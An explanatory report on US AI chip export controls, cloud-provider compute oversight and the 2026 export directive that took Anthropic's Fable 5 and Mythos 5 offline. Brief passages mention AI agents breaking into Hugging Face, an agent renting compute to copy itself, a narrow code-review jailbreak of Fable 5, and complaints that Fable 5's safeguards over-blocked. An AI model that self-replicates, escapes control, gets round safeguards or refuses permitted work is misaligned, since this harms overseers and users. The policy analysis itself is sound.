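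The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

| Buyer's country | Access to chips |
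|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
| Most of the world, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027 (about 50,000 H100s), and more for approved data-centre operators |
| China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that a customer could receive small orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence.

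Operators that wanted more could apply for approval. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a single approval to build in most of the world, but it could put no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. A company from the middle group could get approval for one country at a time, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Approved operators had to meet standards for cyber and physical security, screen staff and customers, and report to BIS.

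Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the offer as access for those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, the conditions on operators were about security, and an operator could meet them while hosting an untested model.

BIS was responding partly to Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. When the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American clouds. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

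### Closed weights but not open ones

The same rule put model weights under US export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some that foreign developers trained on American chips. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for companies that were based in the allied group and kept the weights secure. BIS intended to refuse most other applications. Because the control applied to the weights, a developer could still keep them at home and sell the model's answers to foreign customers.

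BIS exempted open weights for two reasons. US export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has published. BIS also judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one.

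Under these exemptions, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights to the whole world, including China. Every stronger open model, from any country, would also have reduced the number of closed models under control. So the control could work only as long as the leading developers chose to keep their weights closed.

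### Why BIS never enforced the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex, and damaged relations with other countries. The last complaint had some force, since Poland, a NATO ally, faced a limit that Germany did not. But because BIS dropped the rule before most of its requirements applied, nobody learned whether operators would have accepted the security conditions or whether BIS could have checked them.

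BIS issued guidance in place of the rule. It warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and suggested ways to prevent smuggling. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains, it also addressed cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called this a warning sign that the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence.

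The withdrawal also left exporters unsure about an older rule. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did.

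Many companies believed that a Chinese firm could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to China.

### Sales by negotiation

With the country limits gone, the US government bargained with individual buyers. Exporters still needed licences for most of the Middle East, so the government could offer licences in exchange for concessions. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones to prevent the diversion of chips to third parties.

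In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip has a TPP of 54,000, that comes to 1.89 billion TPP per company, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let a whole country import without an approved operator. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement gave little detail, so outsiders can't tell how long the requirements last or what happens if a company breaks them.

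The US terms for selling chips to China are public. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. Exporters can now apply to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000. The limit allows the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, but excludes the newer B200, whose TPP is about 36,000.

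Besides the customer checks and the cap at half of US volume, the terms in the Federal Register require the exporter to certify that the sale won't use up factory capacity needed for American orders. According to Baker McKenzie, the exporter must also consider the end uses of anyone who will get remote access to the chips.

The independent test of each shipment must take place in the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips imported for testing would presumably incur a 25% tariff, which took effect on the same day as the policy. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so requiring a US test lets the government collect money on sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

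The conditions on these deals serve several purposes. The Emirati investments and the tariff bring in money, and the volume cap protects American buyers. The security conditions are harder to enforce, especially in China, where US officials have little chance of inspecting a data centre without the Chinese government's help.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore also restricted.

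An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can thus rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without crossing the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or 223 of its B300s, would exceed it.

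This limit is low for a data centre but fairly generous for a developer. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 757 H100s running at full speed would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, and more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could therefore train a serious model but probably not a frontier one, and it would have ample compute to adapt another developer's published model.

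An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single pool, even if the link is only digital. But a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. If it connected the chips for one training run, BIS might be able to argue that the sites had become linked, but each operator would see only its own part of the run.

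The threshold also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's explanation of the rule includes data centres whose unrestricted customers train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. On a broad reading, a data centre in Germany may need a licence if a French developer rents 2,000 chips there and licenses its model to a Chinese carmaker. BIS removed the old control on model weights in the same document, but here it uses chip controls to influence who receives a model.

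### Checking the customer's customers

An exporter can't avoid asking who will use the chips, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the exporter to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. It wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to hide their links to China. If the data centre won't or can't supply enough information, and the exporter doesn't resolve the doubt before shipping, BIS presumes the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

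The operator needs the chips, so it has a reason to cooperate. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the operator's contracts may not let it demand the necessary facts. A customer's ownership papers also won't show whether the customer is training a model for someone in Shanghai.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a chip shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that a change of use after delivery could require one. The chips' owner or operator would then have to get the licence, even if it is an American company.

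Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS issued the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". An application alone is not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited buyers. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. The Commerce Department can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight report a similar licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals between approved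 parties, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries.

### The exception for recommender systems

The new control lets a restricted company rent any amount of compute if the company uses it only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos in an app. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest existing items. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a system that generates new content does not qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

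BIS says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is plausible for weapons design and hacking, but less convincing for disinformation, which BIS also lists as a concern, because recommender systems on social networks influence what millions of people see.

This exception depends on how the customer uses the chips each day, since the same hardware could rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night. Ruling out such training would take evidence from the cloud provider, which can see only some of what its customers run. A report filed with BIS or a check on the customer's ownership would not be enough.

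### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time sends none of these to the customer. For this reason, WilmerHale notes, BIS used to advise cloud companies that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity.

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended the statute to cloud services. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. Critics can fairly ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that power.

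BIS says it regulates the chips, not the rental service. Under the new rule, the licence covers exporting chips to a data centre, re-exporting them or transferring them within a foreign country. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the chips do not move. This is consistent with the export regulations, which already define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user.

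The argument is strongest for new shipments, since exporters have long needed licences for goods they knew would be used for certain purposes. It is reasonable for a data centre that takes on new Chinese customers. It is weakest for a data centre that keeps serving its existing Chinese customers, because no chips move and their use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition a licence would lift in that case. BIS may be relying more on the operator's need for future shipments than on its legal power over the chips already installed.

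A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company might have to break the rule and raise the argument when BIS tries to fine it.

### The claim that the restriction dates from 2023

BIS also says that some remote access has required a licence since 2023, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* introduced the control on chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this phrase always covered chips exported on such a company's behalf, including when the company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises exporters who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

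This older control and the new one overlap only partly. The examples below assume that an exporter knowingly supplies H100s to a data centre in Germany:

| Rental | Licence under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it? | Licence under the 2026 control? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of 10,000 chips to a Chinese AI company | No, 7% of capacity | No, 11.1 million TPP |
| 700 of 1,000 chips to the same company | Yes, 70% of capacity | No, 11.1 million TPP |
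| 2,000 of 10,000 chips to the same company | No, 20% of capacity | Yes, 31.7 million TPP |
| 2,000 of 10,000 chips to a Chinese shop, only for recommending products | No, 20% of capacity | No, but the exporter must report it |

Neither control would apply if the same chips were in Virginia, because they would not have been exported. This rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in the United States.

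National Law Review mocks the claim about 2023 as a conjuring trick, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable". The wording can support BIS's reading when a data centre exists mainly to serve one Chinese tenant, since the chips are then "for" that tenant in an ordinary sense. But an exporter reading it in 2023 could hardly have worked out that the limit was half the capacity.

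BIS's later conduct also weakens its case. In May 2025 it called training models for Chinese companies a warning sign, which is a mild description if that work often needed a licence already. A year later, it confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force but told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips for the time being (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Exporters who relied on these statements have a good argument that BIS didn't give them fair warning.

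### Conditions on use without safety tests

The November 2026 rule imposes a condition that can last for as long as a data centre uses the chips. The Diffusion Rule would have imposed such a condition on approved operators, and BIS now imposes one on anyone with covered chips outside the United States.

Like the terms for sales to China, though, this condition covers security, not the safety of the resulting systems. The rule would let an Australian company train a model on 100,000 exported chips without testing whether it helps people make nerve agents. A Chinese company that wanted 800 chips to study how to make models refuse to give such help would need a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could make testing a term of an individual licence, but the rule doesn't require this. The weight control has ended, but the government has not stopped using export law on finished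 models. In 2026 it issued a directive about one that was already on release.

Export controls might still affect safety indirectly by making compute more expensive for Chinese developers. As in Jensen and colleagues' model, this could help or hurt safety, depending on how large a lead it gives American companies. BIS's rules do not require American or Chinese developers to do safety work.

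## Cloud providers as the point where conditions are checked

A condition on compute works only if someone can tell whether the customer is meeting it. The American exception for recommender systems, for example, depends on what a customer's chips are doing from one hour to the next. The exporter who sold the chips can't see that. The company running the data centre is better placed to check because it knows who rents its chips and for how long, and it can also switch them off.

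Several researchers have proposed that governments enforce rules on AI through cloud providers. Providers can already measure compute well and can probably recognise a very large training run. They can't tell from these measurements whether the resulting model is dangerous, so they can check limits on compute much better than requirements about a model's dangers.

### Customer checks above a threshold

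In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks like those in banking. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to run such checks, even when they rented out the most advanced chips.

The scheme would use a threshold, measured in total operations, that the government would revise as training methods improved. Providers would check the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, which would have little noticeable effect on small customers, and could forbid providers from selling large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List.

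Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting to Chinese companies. A government can't recall a chip once it has left the country, but a provider can end a rental on any day. The government could therefore let a Chinese company rent a few chips and cut it off if it began to use thousands. (The November 2026 export rule does claim authority over chips already abroad, but a legal claim doesn't disconnect a machine.)

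They add in a footnote that providers should make sure a customer is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI agent tries to rent compute to copy itself. That worry was remote in 2023 but seems less so since AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

The scheme identifies developers but specifies little about what they must do next. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded large-scale deployment, so a separate law would have to set any requirements for released models.

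### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers a larger role. It compares them to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. Providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, hardware and network. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for providers with enough compute to train frontier models.

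As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores data on who used which chips and when. Providers already do this for billing. A regulator might see the records only on request, for instance to trace the developer of a model that had caused an accident, or might require automatic reports of the largest training runs.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier compares what a customer says it did with data on how it used the machines. Suppose a law requires developers to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a customer that rented enough chips for such a run says it trained several smaller models instead. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim and, if it doesn't, refer the case to the regulator.

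Finally, a provider acting as an enforcer can withhold compute until a developer proves that it has notified the government, slow down a suspicious job, or close an account. Closing an account is easy, but stopping a particular model is much harder because the provider normally can't tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to keep records, but not to verify that conditions were met. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers write safety conditions into their terms of service. This would be quick because it needs no new law, but it would give a few companies power over developers who may be their competitors.

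### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of several more. The evidence that providers hold answers some questions well and others not at all:

| Question | Evidence | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity documents, payment details, IP addresses | Fair, but a determined customer can falsify much of it |
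| How much compute could the customer have used? | Type of chip and hours billed | Strong, and very hard to falsify |
| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Network traffic, power use, how busy the chips are | Probably good for very large jobs, less so if the customer disguises them |
| What data or code does the job use? | None without access to the customer's files | No answer at present |
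| What can the model do? | None | Someone has to test the model |
| Who will use the model, and for what? | None beyond the customer's own statement | No reliable answer |

Chip-hours give an upper limit on the size of a training run. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer can have used at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider knows that the customer may have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but can't have passed 10²⁶. Real training runs use only part of a chip's speed. At 40%, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁵, only just above the EU's threshold. Chip-hours don't show whether the customer trained one large model or 50 small ones.

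The provider has to determine whether a job is training a model or serving one to the public. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A model that serves the public would normally have much more outside traffic, and its workload would rise and fall with demand.

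Researchers have tested this kind of classification on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at MIT. Their software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model architectures a job used. Other classifiers did about as well on scientific computing jobs, and some of these classifiers used only power readings. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

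Even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider's software checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that the provider must report by law, and it misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six warnings will be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the software's result, and investigating when the two differ or the result is inconclusive.

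Chip-hours, power use and traffic do not show whether a model is safe, because two training runs with the same figures could produce a translation model and a model that designs toxins. A provider can enforce a rule such as "report every run above this size" largely on its own. To enforce a rule such as "test the model for help with biological weapons before release", it would need a certificate from whoever did the test, and could itself only refuse compute to a developer without one.

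Tracking how a finished model is used is even harder. *Beyond Training* points out that checks on training cover large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas checks on running models have to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other software. A cloud provider may know which company rents its servers but nothing about the people who use that company's chatbot. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no cloud provider is involved.

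### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to run a Customer Identification Program for foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the requirements to also cover domestic customers above a compute threshold, since an American developer could build a dangerous model as well.

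The proposal's identity checks were based on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Its duty to report training was based on Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks. It is unclear whether the department has since finalised, shelved or formally withdrawn those checks, so the proposal is not safe to cite as law in force.

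The question still matters because the November 2026 export rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the government will clarify this point. If the 2024 proposal had been finalised, the government could at least have learned which Chinese companies were renting chips in those data centres.

### Logging how a company divides its compute

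Customer checks show who has compute, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to show how they use it. They aim to move compute to other work in order to slow research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for such research from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

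The company would log every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and who started it. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. For jobs that run a model, it would include which model and whether the output goes back into training. The company would convert usage on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

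The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities group. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving it as soon as possible to a document with heavier penalties for lying, such as the company's financial reports.

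These logs would contain far more than a cloud provider can see, but the company being checked would write them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor must confirm both that the company uses its known compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that almost every limit on AI development depends on the second check, because a company could otherwise break the limit on hidden machines. Cloud providers could be most useful for this second check, since an auditor could compare the company's log with the chip-hours on the providers' invoices.

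Dean and Larsen claim that an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. This figure is their estimate, not a measured result from a real audit. It assumes auditing measures beyond the basic procedure, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

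Any such figure also depends on what counts as capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit they can't define precisely. Two honest auditors might agree on how many chip-hours a project used and still classify the project differently.

Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the limit. The blog version considers a cap of 15% on capabilities research. If the error is six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is two fifths above the cap. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the company might be using 15.9%. Auditors could easily tell a company at 66% from one at 20% in either case, but with an error of six percentage points they would struggle to tell whether a company close to the cap had exceeded it.

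The logs could also help with internal models, which the EU's AI Act may only partly cover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a lag rule that would let a company use only models several months old for its own AI research. They think a compute cap is about as good or slightly better. Lifland points out that the lag rule needs compute records too, because an auditor must make sure no internal job is running a newer model.

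### Privacy and trade secrets

A provider that monitors its customers for the government could learn a lot about their business. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would affect only the few companies that use enough compute to build or run frontier systems, and that providers already collect most of the data. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. This reply is fair for training runs but weaker for running models, because, as *Beyond Training* notes, monitoring individual requests affects the privacy of the people who make them. A government could avoid much of this problem by collecting only the total chip-hours used to run models.

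Trade secrets are a bigger problem, especially if the inspector works for a foreign government. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for an inspector to check a data centre without seeing its files. Devices on the network record evidence of what the machines are doing. The operator keeps the recordings and gives the inspector only a signed hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the operator altered the recording. Later the inspector picks some recordings at random, and the operator must enter them into a secure computer that both sides trust, which gives the inspector only a summary in an agreed format.

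Designs like this are unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy today. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a discouraging precedent. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish a test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

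Domestic rules are easier in this respect because a national regulator can be punished for breaking a promise of confidentiality, and cloud customers already trust the provider with their work.

### Companies that own their data centres

Some of the most advanced developers have their own data centres, so as providers they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues answer that the duties should cover internal use too, so a company can't escape them by saying it has no customer. Egan and Heim thought this could be desirable but called for more research.

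Extending the duties closes the legal gap but doesn't provide an independent check. A close partnership between a developer and a cloud company creates a milder version of this problem, because a provider that profits from a developer's success has little reason to report that developer. Dean and Larsen's outside auditor is a better solution in both cases. The auditor would still need a reliable count of the company's chips, which could come from the firms that sold them.

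### Training divided among several providers

A developer could split a training run among several providers to stay below a threshold, much as criminals break up a large payment to avoid a bank's automatic report. Heim and colleagues recommend that all providers report in the same format, so that a regulator can add up each customer's total compute use. This works only if providers identify each customer's ultimate owner, since parts of the run may be in the names of different subsidiaries.

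Providers could also compare records directly, but sharing customer information with competitors may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim therefore ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Neither measure helps if some of the work is done in a country that doesn't participate, so both papers treat international agreement as essential in the long run.

### Legal authority

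Neither the 2024 proposal nor the export rules cover American customers who rent chips in the United States, so requiring cloud providers in general to check these customers would probably take a new law. Operators of public clusters don't need one, because they can put the checks in their contracts with users. Bristol, for example, reserves the right to ask what a project is doing.

Companies could also act without a law, but agreeing on limits together is legally risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact among AI companies to slow development could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law may forbid. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the firm says government involvement and possibly new legislation will be important. A company that publishes its own compute figures, without agreeing on a limit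 with its rivals, should be safer. A statute could protect the companies and require the audits. It could also set out when a provider must cut off a customer, which SB 1047 left open.

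## Restricted release of frontier models in 2026

A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer, as a cloud provider can, and it can also see what the customer asks the model to do. In 2026 the leading American developers used this control to offer their strongest models to selected customers first. The US government soon began to influence the selection, and in June it issued an export directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline for 18 days. Unlike the chip rules, these restrictions depended partly on how the models behaved.

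### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a preview version of its new model, Claude Mythos, only to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners, about 50 at first, would use the preview to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

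Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. The company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200. It looked for partners whose software many people rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new partners. The government did not yet have a formal role in access.

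On 9 June Anthropic launched two newer models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Claude Mythos 5, the more capable version, remained restricted. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with the April preview, including a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) that says Anthropic released "Mythos 5" in April.

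A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was difficult. Many users later complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, so Anthropic may have given up some precision to release the model.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

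President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Among other things, the order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

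The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to another law firm's note on Mondaq (2026).

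The order defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export law. A third says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials leave off a partner list can't use the order to sue.

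### The export directive on Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026). The requirement also applied inside the United States, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic read it as covering all foreign nationals, including those it employed. US export rules normally exclude green-card holders from the term "foreign person", so the requirement may have been slightly narrower.

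Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one on a frontier AI model before this.

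Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b), a regulation designed to keep American technology from foreign military-intelligence services. That regulation seems poorly suited to a ban that also covered Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's staff.

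The first ground is broad enough to cover a whole technology, but the same section of the act provides for several agencies to identify such technologies together. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the directive had no interagency review and didn't need one. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress wrote that the directive appears to be a significant new use of export-control powers.

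The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believes officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

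Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic admitted that somebody probably would eventually. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

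These are the claims of a company defending its product, and outsiders can't weigh them against the government's evidence because the government hasn't published it. The argument about the standard is still a good one, because if no developer can prevent every jailbreak, a government needs to say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to its *Newsroom*.

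### How access returned

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, became available again first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it, but he did not release Fable 5 (Gold (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). Tech Policy Press reports that the letter listed the organisations and let their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use the model. Nationality therefore mattered much less once an organisation was on the list.

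The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and MeriTalk mentions new safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, a description that another developer would struggle to test its own model against.

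Mondaq notes that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let it obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than go to court.

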